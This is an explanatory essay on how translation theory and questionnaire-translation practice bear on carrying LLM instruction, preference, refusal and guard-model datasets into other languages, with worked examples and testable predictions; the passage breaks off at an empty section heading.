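# Translation theory and the building of safety and preference datasets across languages

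## What the datasets contain and three ways to carry them into another language

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, mostly from the web. This lets the model continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline to help with a burglary. Developers add those behaviours in a second stage, using much smaller datasets that people or other models have written for the purpose.

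Most of those datasets are in English. A developer who wants the same behaviour in Hindi or Kazakh can translate them, adapt them for their new readers, or find speakers of the language to write new ones. Translators of scripture, plays and advertisements have long argued over a similar choice. Translation theory grew out of that argument and concerns what a translated text should keep from its original and what may change. A training dataset is an unusual text to translate because its main reader is a machine. The translation must preserve whatever makes an item teach the intended behaviour, and that depends on the kind of item.

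### Four kinds of data

Instruction data pairs a request with a good answer. A preference pair consists of one request, two answers and a label marking the better one. Refusal examples are instruction data in which the request is harmful and the good answer declines it. A guard model is a classifier that developers run beside the chat model as a filter. Its data consists of requests or answers with labels such as "safe" or "unsafe". In the table below, the instruction item comes from Aya, a multilingual collection that Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) describe in *Aya Dataset*. The other items are invented.

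| Kind of data | Request | Answer or answers | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction data | "What is nasi lemak?" (in Malay) | A paragraph on the Malay dish of rice cooked in coconut milk | None |
| Preference pair | Write a note declining a colleague's wedding invitation | A: two warm sentences. B: a long note with detailed excuses | A is better |
| Refusal example | How do I get into my neighbour's flat while they are away? | A short reply that declines to help | None |
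| Guard-model data | The same request about the flat | None, or the chat model's reply | Unsafe: crime |

Developers fine-tune models on both instruction data and refusal examples. They give the model the request and adjust its weights so that the written answer becomes more probable, word by word. The model therefore learns the answer's wording along with its content, so training on stilted answers makes it more likely to produce them.

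A developer can use preference pairs to train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single score. Training pushes the score for the better answer above the score for the worse one. The developer then has the chat model write many answers, scores them with the reward model, and shifts the chat model towards the kind of answer that scores well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the chat model as the baseline so that the new version does not drift too far. Both methods depend on the difference between the two answers, so an awkward phrase that a translator puts into both should mostly cancel out. But a translation that erases the difference, for example by making both wedding notes equally formal, removes most of what a model could learn from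 the pair.

A guard model learns to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Its training data needs realistic examples of both, including harmless requests that look dangerous, and labels that match what its users would call harmful.

Each item consists of a request, one or two answers, and sometimes a label, and a developer can treat these parts separately. The developer might run the request through a translation system and have a model or a person write a new answer in the target language. New annotators might judge the pair again, or the developer might keep the original label, which assumes that target-language readers would have judged the pair as the original annotators did. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) describes one project that translated preference data into Hindi with a large language model and then used it for fine-tuning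 and DPO.

The parts can be described separately, but they depend on each other. Singh and colleagues give the example of an English quiz question that asks which is a species of fish, "Bleak" or "Weary". A bleak is a small freshwater fish. The translation system they used turned the options into the Spanish for "discouraged or tired", which left the question without a correct answer. A professional editor restored the fish's Spanish name, but no Spanish version reproduces the original trick, which depends on an English word with two meanings.

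### Translating, adapting and writing afresh

Literal translation, usually done by machine, keeps an item's content and references unchanged. Functional adaptation, also called localization or transcreation in the translation industry, changes references, examples or tone so that the item serves the same purpose for its new readers. In native authoring, speakers of the target language write items from scratch.

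*The Art of Asking* (Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2025) shows how the strategies differ by translating an English request about food for Thanksgiving into German. A literal translation keeps the American holiday, and the answer lists American dishes. To make the wording more natural, the researchers replace "Thanksgiving" with "Erntedankfest", the German harvest festival, and the answer changes to bread, fruit, pumpkin and potato dishes. Finally, they adapt the request culturally by adding "in Germany" and changing the holiday to Christmas, because it matters more in German life.

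It is not obvious which German version is the faithful one. The literal version keeps the event and would suit a German who is expecting American guests. "Erntedankfest" is the nearest dictionary match, but in Germany it is largely a church occasion, so it does less to convey the big family dinner. Christmas keeps the dinner but loses the harvest. A step meant only to make the wording more natural has already changed what the request is about, so the line between translation and adaptation is less clear than the definitions suggest.

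Native authoring produces no German version of this item, because the German writer doesn't start from the Thanksgiving request and might ask about Christmas biscuits or tax returns instead. In a real example from Aya, an Igbo speaker asked how the Igbo celebrate the New Yam festival, and the answer describes a communal feast of thanks, with music, at the end of the farming season. The subject is close to Thanksgiving, but translating and adapting an American request would probably not have produced this question. Native authoring changes which questions are in the dataset as well as how they are phrased.

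The Thanksgiving item is a simplified example. In the actual experiment, Mora and colleagues machine-translated about 10,000 English requests from real users into each of 12 European languages, then had a language model rewrite the translations. Their instructions for cultural adaptation resembled a brief for a human localizer. They told the model to replace holidays and idioms with well-known local equivalents, and to swap foreign places for local ones when the place was incidental but keep any place that was essential to the facts. The model also had to leave technical material alone and preserve meaning throughout.

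One user asked whether a person in the UK can hold a permanent job and a part-time job at once. The Spanish adaptation rightly keeps the UK, but it changes the question slightly by asking about a *full-time* job and a part-time one. A permanent job need not be full-time. Nobody reading only the Spanish would notice the change, because the sentence reads naturally.

In practice builders mix the strategies. The common hybrids are:

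- **Translate, then rewrite.** A machine produces a draft and a person or a model repairs it. Aya's organizers loaded about a million machine-translated items into their editing platform as raw material, and 7,757 of the items they finally released are translations that volunteers had improved.
- **Translate the request, generate the answer.** Mora and colleagues did this after the rewriting step, with the same model writing the answers directly in the target language. The answer then has no English original whose phrasing could show through, though it does inherit the habits of the model that wrote it.
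- **Translate a template, then fill it locally.** A template is a sentence with slots, such as "I am a [descriptor] who is [descriptor]". One English bias test expands 26 templates and around 600 descriptors into some 460,000 sentences. A builder can translate the 26 sentences and fill the slots with local names and groups. The saving is large, but in a language with grammatical gender the words around each slot have to agree with whatever goes into it.

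Small changes to a request matter more when a model generates a new answer. Mora and colleagues compared the characters in the translated requests with those in their culturally adapted versions and found a difference of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers to those requests differed by 0.67. Some of that difference would appear anyway, because a model rarely words a long answer the same way twice, and the comparison does not separate out this variation. Still, the Thanksgiving example shows that changing one noun in the request can change the whole menu in the answer. Models trained on the adapted requests outscored a model trained on the plain translations.

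Safety datasets show the same spread of methods. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies and found many that relied on automatic translation alone. Others had people check a small sample, translated by hand, altered prompts to fit the local context, or wrote everything themselves. The LinguaSafe test combines translated, adapted and native prompts across 12 languages. Datasets can also be translated into English, as in *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), which pairs 5,717 prompts written in Kazakh with English translations.

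### How much of the data is English

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) provides the best count of safety datasets, cataloguing 144 open ones published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) are only in English and ten are only in Chinese, while Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one each. The remaining 16 combine English with at least one other language. One dataset covers 106 languages because its builders machine-translated English test cases. The other 143 together cover 31 languages.

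Röttger and colleagues found that 112 of the 144 datasets were made only for evaluation, and just six consist of good exchanges written for training. Open safety training data of that sort is scarce in any language, and there can be very little of it outside English. The team found datasets through suggestions from Twitter and Reddit and the reference lists of known papers, a method that could miss datasets circulating in other languages.

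The figure is now two years old. Krasnodębska and colleagues repeat it in 2026, but they take it from the same catalogue, so they don't independently confirm it. New datasets have appeared since, both in English and in other languages, such as the Kazakh one, so the share could have risen or fallen.

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 300 publications from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops. English-only safety papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese, the next most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. About half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied.

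Singh and colleagues compared the main instruction datasets and found that several of the best known, such as Alpaca and P3, are entirely English. Okapi is 45% English and Bactrian-X is 2%, but the other languages in both come from machine translation, combined in Bactrian-X with model-generated answers. A low English share is therefore weak evidence that speakers of the other languages wrote any of the data.

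### What it took to write Aya

Aya shows how much work the alternative takes. Cohere's research lab, Cohere For AI, spent a year organizing volunteers to write and edit requests and answers in their own languages. 2,997 people registered from 119 countries, or 110 according to the companion paper, *Aya Model* (2024). They produced 204,114 items in 65 languages, the largest human-curated multilingual instruction dataset at the time. Of these, 138,844 were new and the rest were edited versions of existing items.

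*Aya Model* describes human-written instruction data as "far more expensive to collect". The project gives no price per item because its contributors worked for leaderboard points, small gifts and the standing of their language. Collection was still difficult. The average contributor was active for five days. The organizers aimed to support 101 languages, but some never reached the 50 contributions needed for release. Malagasy ended with 14,597 items and Kurdish with 79. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers started strongly but withdrew when civil war broke out.

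The typical language had 15 contributors, few enough for individual habits to matter. In 12 languages, five people or fewer wrote everything, including Zulu and Sindhi, which had one contributor each. Data described as "written by native speakers" can therefore reflect one person's interests and idea of a good answer. Contributors' experience also varied. One volunteer submitted 3,684 items across three languages, many of them extracts of text with their continuations and no request.

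When Aya's volunteers rated samples from each source, they approved about 81% of the original items that volunteers had written, compared with about 50% of those from xP3, an earlier collection that applies templates to existing datasets. Translated data fell in between. The raters were judging fellow contributors in a project that ranked people partly on such ratings, so the gap may somewhat overstate the advantage of Aya's original items.

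The same project built a second collection by applying templates to existing datasets and machine-translating others. It came to 513 million items in 114 languages, roughly 2,500 for every item that a volunteer wrote or edited. That ratio overstates how much more content the second collection has, because translation repeats the same source items in many languages. Even so, the difference in size explains why most builders translate first.

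It is an empirical question how much is lost when a dataset is translated or adapted rather than written by speakers of the language, and the answer may differ between kinds of data. For each kind, researchers need to compare a model trained on translated or adapted items with one trained on items that speakers wrote. If the models behave differently, researchers also need to find out whether the request, the answer or the label caused the difference.

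## What theories of translation predict will be lost

Translation theorists disagree about whether a translator should protect the form of the original, the reader's reaction, the purpose of the translation, or the foreignness of the text. A translator who protects one often has to give up another, so each theory also predicts what will be lost.

### What the target language forces a translator to add

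Differences in grammar force some changes whatever the translator intends. In *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), the Russian-born linguist Roman Jakobson used the example "I hired a worker". To translate it into Russian, a translator has to know whether the hiring was completed and whether the worker was a man or a woman, because Russian grammar requires a choice. The Russian version then omits whether it was "a worker" or "the worker", which English requires. Translating an isolated sentence back and forth can therefore remove most of its original content.

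Jakobson concluded that languages differ in what their speakers must convey, and hardly at all in what they can. Speakers of any language can express any knowledge, if necessary by borrowing a word or describing the thing. Chukchi speakers in Siberia, for instance, called a screw a "rotating nail". He made an exception for poetry and puns, where the form of the words carries part of the meaning. The quiz question about the fish called a bleak falls under that exception.

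Less is lost in translation when the context is richer, but many requests in instruction data are only a sentence or two long and don't show who is asking. English "you" doesn't indicate how well two people know each other, while a translator into French or Hindi has to choose a pronoun that does. If a translation system makes the same choice ten thousand times, the model trained on its output learns a consistent way of addressing people that no annotator chose.

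### Same form or same effect

In *Principles of Correspondence*, Eugene Nida (1964), an American linguist who worked with Bible translators, distinguished two kinds of equivalence, the relation that ought to hold between a text and its translation. They differ in what should stay the same when something has to change. In formal equivalence, the translator matches the form and content of the source as closely as possible, sentence for sentence and concept for concept, and explains the rest in notes. In dynamic equivalence, the translator tries to give new readers substantially the same relationship to the message as the original readers had. Nida defined a dynamic-equivalence translation as "the closest natural equivalent to the source-language message", so it must still reflect the meaning and intent of the source.

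Nida's best-known example comes from Paul's letter to the Romans, which tells a congregation to greet one another with a holy kiss. A formally equivalent translation keeps the kiss and adds a footnote about ancient greetings. J. B. Phillips, whose New Testament Nida cites for seeking equivalent effect, translated the greeting as "a hearty handshake all around".

Sometimes no choice of words can preserve what an act means. In the Gospels, Jesus's followers honour him by spreading branches in his path. Nida reports that in many areas of West Africa, people sweep a chief's path clean, and throwing a branch into it is a grave insult. Even if the translator gets every word right, readers there will take the honour for an insult. Preference pairs have the same weakness, because new readers may prefer the answer that the original readers rejected, even when both are translated correctly. Nida thought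 footnotes dealt with most such cases, but a label that marks answer A as better can't include one.

Nida expected differences between cultures to cause more trouble than differences between grammars. If this holds for datasets, an English item about renting a flat may lose more when translated into German than an item about photosynthesis would when translated into Zulu.

Peter Newmark thought equal effect favored readers too much at the author's expense. He wanted translations of expressive texts to stay close to the original even where readers would not understand them, according to *Towards a Better General Theory of Equivalent Effect* (1996). Juliane House (2001), in *Translation Quality Assessment*, objects that nobody can measure whether two sets of readers respond equivalently, and that tests based on ratings and reading aloud have failed to capture a translation's quality. Her objection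 is weaker for preference data, where the original readers' response is recorded as a label and a dataset builder can ask new annotators the same question.

### Purpose as the measure

Reiß and Vermeer (2014), in *Towards a General Theory of Translational Action*, first published in German in 1984, dropped equal effect as a general requirement. They made the quality of a translation depend on its skopos, the Greek word for purpose. They wrote this as Trl. = f(sk), meaning that a translation is a function of its skopos. The purpose depends on who will receive the text. For example, a translator of Genesis should reproduce the sound of the words if readers want a magical text, follow the target culture's literary standards if they want a beautiful one, and convey the meaning if they want information.

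Their rules have a fixed order, with the translation's purpose at the top. Further down is the rule that the translation must make sense to its new readers, followed by the rule that it must cohere with the source. They call a translation adequate if the translator's choices consistently serve its purpose. Equivalence is the special case in which that purpose requires the translation to keep the original's function.

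Reiß and Vermeer also hold that translation is irreversible, which matters for back-translation, a common way of checking datasets. A builder translates the new version back into the source language and looks for differences from the original. This check suits literal translation but misleads when the translator has adapted the text. If a German item rightly replaces Thanksgiving with Christmas, for example, the change will look like a mistake in the back-translation.

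Someone must tell the translator the purpose. Functionalists call these instructions a translation brief, which states what the text is for, who will read it and in what circumstances. A brief for the burglary refusal might name Korean adults as the readers, require an unmistakable refusal, and leave the form of address to the translator. Nord writes in *Defining Translation Functions* that the rule of purpose is a norm and does not describe what most translators do.

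Nord (2018), in *A functional typology of translations*, distinguishes two kinds of translation that a brief can call for. A documentary translation is a text about another text. It shows readers how someone in the source culture communicated with an audience there, as when a newspaper renders a foreign politician's words literally. An instrumental translation works as a text in its own right, like a "No entry" sign or a manual, and readers need not notice that it is a translation. Nord illustrates confusion between the two with a Munich tourist leaflet that opens with the German proverb that love passes through the stomach. The French translator attributed it to "a German proverb", which turns a familiar opening into a piece of information. The Spanish version calls it a well-known saying, although Spanish readers have never heard it.

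Literally translated training data often resembles the Spanish leaflet. A Hindi translation of an American's question about Thanksgiving records what an American asked, but developers train on it as if an Indian user had asked it.

House accepts that function matters but doubts that skopos theory can guide translators. She argues that Reiß and Vermeer never define "function" precisely, and that by treating the original as a mere "offer of information" they leave the translator free to accept or reject it. Dataset builders may face the same problem, since a translator told to "make the model helpful in Hindi" still wouldn't know whether to keep a joke about Congress.

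House argues that the source text determines the kind of translation it needs. A text tied to a particular community, such as a political speech, calls for an overt translation, whose readers know the original was meant for others. A text with no such tie calls for a covert translation, which can pass for an original. Only covert translation needs what House calls a cultural filter, in which the translator adapts the text to the target readers' conventions so that it does for them what the original did for its own readers. House wants evidence from comparative research that the conventions differ before a translator applies the filter. By this definition, most instruction data would call for covert translation, since a request for a cover letter, for example, does not address Americans in particular. A question about the Electoral College would call for overt translation.

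### Domestication, and a quarrel over a handshake

Lawrence Venuti, an American translator and theorist, attacked the fluency that Nida prized. In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), he defines domestication as translation that reduces a foreign text to the values of the target culture, in language so smooth that readers forget about the translator. The alternative is foreignization, in which the translator lets readers notice what is foreign about the text. Venuti criticized the British and American habit of domesticating other literatures, which he saw as an exercise of power over them.

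Venuti's argument is complicated by the fact that safety and preference data is mostly translated from English. Leaving Thanksgiving in a Hindi dataset is a foreignizing technique, but it also makes American life the normal background for a Hindi speaker's assistant, which is close to the dominance he objected to. His point about invisibility is easier to apply. The Spanish question about a full-time job, for example, is fluent but hides a change of meaning.

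The theorists would disagree about Phillips's rendering of Paul's "holy kiss" as a handshake. Nida admired it as an example of how natural a translation can be. Reiß and Vermeer would ask who commissioned it, because it suits a congregation listening on Sunday but not a student of early Christian ritual. House would probably call for an overt translation, since Paul was writing to particular people. Venuti would object to the naturalness Nida admired, because it keeps English readers from learning that people once greeted one another differently.

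Skopos theory, which judges a translation by its purpose, is the easiest of these theories to apply to datasets because it allows a different strategy for each kind of data. Dataset builders also have reason to be suspicious of it, because almost any change can be defended under some purpose, which makes the theory the hardest to prove wrong. Its predictions can be tested only if the builders write down the purpose in advance.

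### Quine's argument that no translation is uniquely right

The theorists discussed so far assume that a source text has a meaning, even if translators cannot always carry it over. The American philosopher W. V. Quine denied that there is a fact about which translation gets the meaning right. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist who meets speakers of an unknown language and has no dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai".

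1. The only evidence for what people mean is what anyone could observe: which sentences they accept or reject, and in what circumstances.
2. That evidence bears on whole sentences. Speakers accept "Gavagai" when a rabbit is in view, but undetached parts of a rabbit are then in view too, and so is a brief stage in a rabbit's life.
3. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after deciding which local words mean "same" and "one". A rival who translates those words differently can keep "rabbit part" and still fit every answer.
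4. Two complete translation manuals could therefore fit all possible evidence and yet give translations that do not agree with each other.
5. Nothing apart from that evidence makes one of the manuals correct.

Quine concludes that translation is indeterminate. The linguist has not merely failed to discover the right manual, because there is no uniquely right one.

Noam Chomsky replied in the late 1960s that the first four steps describe an ordinary problem. Physicists also have more than one theory that fits their evidence, but they do not conclude that there are no facts about the physical world. Quine answered that translation is worse off, because the choice between manuals would stay open even if we knew every truth of physics. The main point of dispute is the fifth premise, which no one has reason to accept if they think speakers' minds contain further facts about what they mean. Quine's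 case for the premise depends on a strict view of what counts as evidence.

Quine's argument matters very little to someone porting a dataset, because his rival translation manuals agree on everything speakers would say or do, so no annotator would label an item differently because of them. Builders also have bilingual colleagues, whom the linguist in Quine's thought experiment lacks. A weaker lesson does carry over. Two words can match on every example a builder checks and differ on the next, so agreement on fifty sample items does not establish that annotators in two languages understand an instruction in the same way. Checking more varied examples reduces this problem, although it would not reduce Quine's.

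### Why refusals are difficult to translate

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people do things by speaking, such as promising, apologizing and betting. Linguists call these speech acts. Someone who says "I'm afraid I can't" is refusing, but the refusal works only if the listener recognizes it. Refusing also risks offence, so speakers soften it, and they learn how to do so as they learn their language.

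In a 1990 study, Leslie Beebe, Tomoko Takahashi and Robin Uliss-Weltz compared how Japanese speakers and Americans soften refusals. They gave a written questionnaire to 20 Japanese speakers answering in Japanese, 20 Japanese speakers answering in English, and 20 Americans. In each of its 12 situations, participants had to turn down a request, invitation, offer or suggestion from someone of higher, equal or lower status. All three groups built refusals from the same parts, such as regret, an excuse or an alternative, but they chose and ordered them differently. Americans adjusted mainly to whether the other person was an equal, while Japanese speakers adjusted to whether the person ranked above or below them and gave vaguer excuses. Those answering in English kept part of the Japanese pattern, much as a literal translator would.

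In *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics* (1989), Shoshana Blum-Kulka, House and Gabriele Kasper used similar questionnaires to study requests and apologies in several languages. Speakers of all the languages relied heavily on conventional forms like "could you", but Argentinian Spanish and Hebrew speakers made blunt requests much more often than Australian English speakers. In related work, Blum-Kulka found that people did not judge the most indirect requests to be the most polite, so a translator cannot make a refusal more courteous simply by making it vaguer.

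House wants a cultural filter to be based on this kind of evidence, but the evidence has gaps. The questionnaires record what small groups of people, decades ago, thought they would write to a boss or a friend. None of the respondents was choosing words for a machine, and it is unclear whether users treat a chatbot as a servant, an equal or an official.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the English answer to the burglary request is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Someone translating it into Japanese must choose a level of formality for the verb: *dekinai* between friends, *dekimasen* in ordinary polite speech, or the humble *itashikanemasu* of customer service. A Korean translator must make a similar choice. The English text doesn't show which level to use, as Jakobson would expect.

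Deciding how far to adapt a refusal is harder. Japanese speakers often decline by saying that something is "a little difficult", *chotto muzukashii desu*, and leaving the listener to infer the refusal. A translator aiming for Nida's natural equivalent might choose this phrase, but a persistent user could think the answer might change, and a classifier trained on English refusals might not label it as a refusal. Reiß and Vermeer allow a translation's purposes to be ranked. Here, refusing unmistakably must rank above being courteous, which points to an explicit *dekimasen* ("I can't") with polite wording around it. Courtesy might well rank first when declining a wedding invitation.

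An American answer to someone in despair may suggest calling 988, the national suicide and crisis line. A literal Hindi translation keeps the number, which won't connect a caller in India to that service, so the advice is accurately translated but useless, possibly when the person most needs help. Substituting India's Tele-MANAS service makes the advice work for most Hindi readers, but not for one in Chicago. The problem is harder in Spanish, because one dataset may serve some twenty countries. The translation brief therefore has to specify a place as well as a language. Where it can't, it is safer to ask where the person is or describe the kind of service to look for, which also avoids giving a number that has since changed.

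The original label may also be wrong for the translated answers. If annotators preferred answer A because it gave a working phone number, that reason no longer applies after a literal translation. Advice to call the police raises a similar problem in countries where attempting suicide is a crime.

A rubric, the set of criteria that annotators apply, might tell them to prefer the answer that treats both sides fairly. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues in *English: Meaning and Culture* (2006) that "fair" has no exact counterpart even in other European languages, which would make this instruction hard to translate. On her account, the word reflects a specifically Anglo idea of people pursuing their own ends within limits that everyone involved can accept. German speakers borrowed *fair* from English although they already had *gerecht*, which is closer to "just". John Rawls's phrase "justice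 as fairness" became *justice comme équité* in French, and *équité* also suggests "equity".

One reply is that people can have a concept without having a word for it. In a 2015 study, Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues had children in seven societies accept or reject unequal shares of sweets. In every society, children came to reject deals that gave them less than their partner. Older children also rejected deals that gave them more, but only in Canada, Uganda and the United States. This suggests that part of the idea of fairness is widespread and part is local, though refusing sweets is quite different from judging a political summary. Another reply comes from Wierzbicka's own method. She paraphrases "fair" in simple words that she believes every language has, so on her own view any language can convey its meaning at greater length.

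For dataset builders, the practical solution is to replace a hard-to-translate word with a paraphrase. "Applies the same standard to both sides and leaves out neither side's main argument" is clumsier than "fair" but much easier to translate. Paraphrasing is more useful in a rubric than in an item, because a shift in the meaning of one rubric word can affect every label that annotators produce with it.

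### Giving a translation model a brief

Developers once had to retrain a translation system to change its style, but users of a large language model can just specify the intended audience. Several teams have measured how this affects the translation.

*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) is the broadest test. Models translated English sentences with and without a short instruction, such as a note that the sentence is a sarcastic message between two female friends. One model translated "I am glad that you agree" into stiff French with the formal *vous*, but switched to *tu* and a lighter tone when given the note. An LLM judge (a language model used in place of a human rater) scored how well each translation suited its purpose, from 0 to 100. On five languages, instructions raised the scores of models with 12 billion parameters or more by about 10 points. In a second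 test on more than 50 languages, a 27-billion-parameter model gained 17 points on average and improved in all but one language.

The pattern fits Jakobson's account fairly well. In the five-language test, conversation gained 16.5 points and how-to texts only 2.5. In the wider test, well-resourced languages whose grammar marks social distinctions, such as Arabic and Japanese, gained more than French or Italian. The main reservation is that the judge scored both versions of each translation against an instruction that only one of them had followed. The gains therefore show that models can follow such an instruction, but not that the resulting translations serve readers better.

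Ratings by humans provide more direct evidence, but on a much smaller scale. In *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, Lai and Li (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate four Spanish newspaper editorials into Chinese. Two professional translators rated the translations made with a translation brief 8.66 out of 10 and those made with a plain request 7.84. Serious style errors fell from 2.0 to 0.5 per text. But phrasing was no more idiomatic, and the translations made with a brief contained a few mistranslations that the others did not.

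Kayano and Sugawara (2025), in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, compared official English versions of 33 Japanese companies' corporate philosophy statements with machine translations. Eighteen native English speakers ranked ChatGPT's translations above the official ones, and ranked those made with a stated purpose highest. Stating the purpose seems to have added only a little, since ChatGPT's translations ranked above the official ones without it too, and one of the two expert evaluators found practically no difference in errors between ChatGPT's translations with and without it.

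In all three studies, human or LLM judges preferred translations made with a brief to plainer ones, but standard automatic metrics scored the plainer ones higher. This is partly because such metrics give higher scores to translations that are closer to the source or to a single reference translation. Builders who use these scores to filter a translated dataset may throw out their best adaptations.

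Merx and colleagues found that adding an instruction raised a small, 4-billion-parameter model's rate of critical failures in Javanese from 7% to 45.5%, mostly because the model answered in the wrong language or did not translate at all. Larger models could write their own brief from the surrounding paragraph, which gave 71% to 80% of the benefit of a curated brief. A typical dataset item has no surrounding paragraph, so builders may have to supply the brief themselves.

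### Five predictions about datasets

These studies assess the translations themselves, and a better translation may not make better training data. The theories still support predictions about what happens when developers train on translated items or reuse their labels.

1. Literal translation preserves knowledge better than manner. Models trained on literally translated instruction data should roughly match models trained on native data in mathematics and general knowledge, but native speakers should rate their open-ended writing lower. An equally large gap on both kinds of task would count against this, and so would raters who find no difference in the writing.

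2. Adaptation repairs references but does not change which subjects people ask about. On questions that local people wrote about their own society, models trained on adapted data should do better than models trained on literal translations, and worse than models trained on the same amount of native data. The prediction fails if adaptation brings no gain, or if it closes the gap completely.

3. Label transfer, the reuse of an original label on a translated item, works when one answer is better because it is correct. It should fail more often when the answers differ in tone, directness or fit with local norms. To test this, builders can have speakers of the target language judge the pairs again, allowing for how often the original annotators disagreed among themselves. If the new judges overturn both kinds of label at the same rate, the prediction is wrong.

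4. Translated safety data covers global harms, which people recognize almost everywhere, better than local harms, which depend on a society's groups, history or law. A guard model trained on translations should come close to a natively trained one on requests about burglary or explosives and fall well behind on local slurs and taboos. Similar gaps on both would count against this.

5. Translated refusals carry over the decision to refuse but not the manners. Native speakers should find them less appropriate than locally written refusals, and rewriting them in a local style should improve those ratings without making the model comply with more harmful requests. The prediction fails if native speakers see no difference, or if the more courteous model also becomes easier to talk round.

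## What survey and test researchers learned from translating questionnaires

Psychologists and survey researchers translate questionnaires to compare answers across countries, and a bad translation can make two countries look different when they are not. They therefore have to show that readers responded as predicted, which translation theorists seldom have to do. A questionnaire item is also about as short as a request in a dataset and gives about as little context.

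In 1997 the cross-cultural psychologists Fons van de Vijver and Kwok Leung divided the options for producing a questionnaire in another language into three types: adoption, adaptation and assembly. These correspond roughly to literal translation, functional adaptation and native authoring.

### Adoption, adaptation and assembly

In adoption, researchers translate the whole questionnaire closely. He and van de Vijver (2012) write in *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research* that this is the most common choice because it is cheap and allows comparison across all language versions. It works only if the original items cover the subject adequately in every culture.

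In adaptation, researchers translate most items closely and change those that wouldn't work in the new setting. For example, a scale that measures how much people try to make themselves look good has an item about checking the safety of one's car before a long trip. This item doesn't apply to most students in developing countries, so it needs a different example there.

Assembly means writing a new questionnaire. Researchers use it when neither of the other methods would give an accurate measure, but they can't compare its scores numerically with scores from the original.

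As in skopos theory, the choice depends on the purpose. A study that ranks thirty countries has good reason to adopt, while a clinic looking for depressed patients in one city has more reason to adapt or assemble. He and van de Vijver cite a study in which depressed Chinese outpatients complained mainly of physical symptoms, while Australian outpatients more often stressed low mood and anxious thoughts. A closely translated questionnaire about mood might miss some of the Chinese patients.

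Researchers can also write a questionnaire separately in each culture and then give all of them to respondents in every culture, an approach He and van de Vijver call convergence. In 2003 Fanny Cheung and colleagues gave Chinese and American respondents both a Western personality questionnaire and one developed in China. Only the Chinese questionnaire covered interpersonal relatedness, a dimension of personality, and only the Western one covered openness. Even a good translation of either questionnaire would not have revealed what it lacked.

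### Back-translation and the errors it hides

The psychologist Richard Brislin popularized back-translation in 1970. In its basic form it has four steps:

1. A bilingual person translates the questionnaire into the target language.
2. A second bilingual person, who has not seen the original, translates it back.
3. The researchers compare the original with the back-translation.
4. Where the two differ, they look for the cause and correct the translation, repeating the cycle if necessary.

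Back translation lets researchers check a translation into a language they can't read. But Behr and Hanke (2019) point out in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations* that it means nobody assesses the text respondents will see. In one of their English-German examples, "campaigning" in an item about charities was translated back as "election campaigning", which exposed a mistranslation. In another, "a club, society or association" was translated back as "an association, a collective or a federation", which raised a false alarm because the translation was acceptable.

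The third example is an error that back-translation could not detect. The German version of "I have felt downhearted and depressed" used *depressiv*, which suggests the illness more than a passing mood. The back-translator naturally wrote "depressed", so the two English versions matched. But a German who had been miserable all week and was not ill might still have answered no.

Brislin knew of such problems. A skilled back-translator can turn a clumsy translation into good English, and two translators may use the same conventional but inexact word pair. Steve Dept notes in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys* that back-translation into English also hides whether the translator chose a formal or an informal "you". Dept co-founded a company that sells more elaborate checks, but anyone who knows German can confirm that "du" and "Sie" both become "you"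 in English.

In *Assessing the use of back translation*, Behr (2017) examined the back-translation records of a large European survey. Additional people who compared the same back-translations with the originals did not consistently flag the same flaws. Native speakers who read the translations directly found many problems that back-translation had not revealed. Builders who filter safety data by back-translation face the same risk, which is probably greater if one model translates in both directions, because it can make the same wrong pairing twice.

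### Changing the source and working in teams

In back-translation, the English text stays fixed. In 1970 Oswald Werner and Donald Campbell proposed decentering, in which researchers also revise the source text until no language serves as the standard for the others. They draft an item, try it in the other languages, and rewrite every version, including the English, when one of them causes a problem. Even in English, the item about the car might become one about preparing carefully for a long journey. Researchers usually remove references to places and currencies, unless those references are part of what they want to measure.

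Decentering is only possible while the source can still change. The European Social Survey has used a more limited version of it. *Advance translation in the 5th round of the European Social Survey (ESS)* (Dorer, 2011) describes how two teams translated a draft questionnaire to find problems. Their comments ranged from grammar to cultural differences, and the survey's designers changed some of the English questions before sending the final version to the participating countries.

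Janet Harkness developed TRAPD, the team procedure that many survey researchers now prefer. The name stands for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation (Behr and Zabal, 2020, *Documenting Survey Translation*). Two translators work independently. If one writes *depressiv* and the other *niedergeschlagen* ("downcast"), the disagreement draws attention to the problem. They then meet a reviewer to reconcile their versions, and an adjudicator makes the final decisions. Members of the target population try out the questionnaire. The team records the reasons for its word choices throughout so that later users can see them.

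Researchers later compared team translation with simple back-translation, starting from the same English–German drafts. Team translation removed all 29 problems in the drafts, while back-translation left 22. But when web respondents were given both versions of 15 items, their answers differed significantly on only five, and the researchers could clearly trace only one of those differences to an error that back-translation had left.

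That is reassuring for surveys, but two translations can produce similar averages even when people interpret them differently. One item asked whether a country should limit immigration to protect its "national way of life". The German versions used either *Kultur* ("culture") or *Lebensweise* ("way of living") and produced similar average answers. When asked what they had in mind, people who read *Kultur* mentioned language and fundamental values more often than those who read *Lebensweise*.

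### When a translated word changed the result

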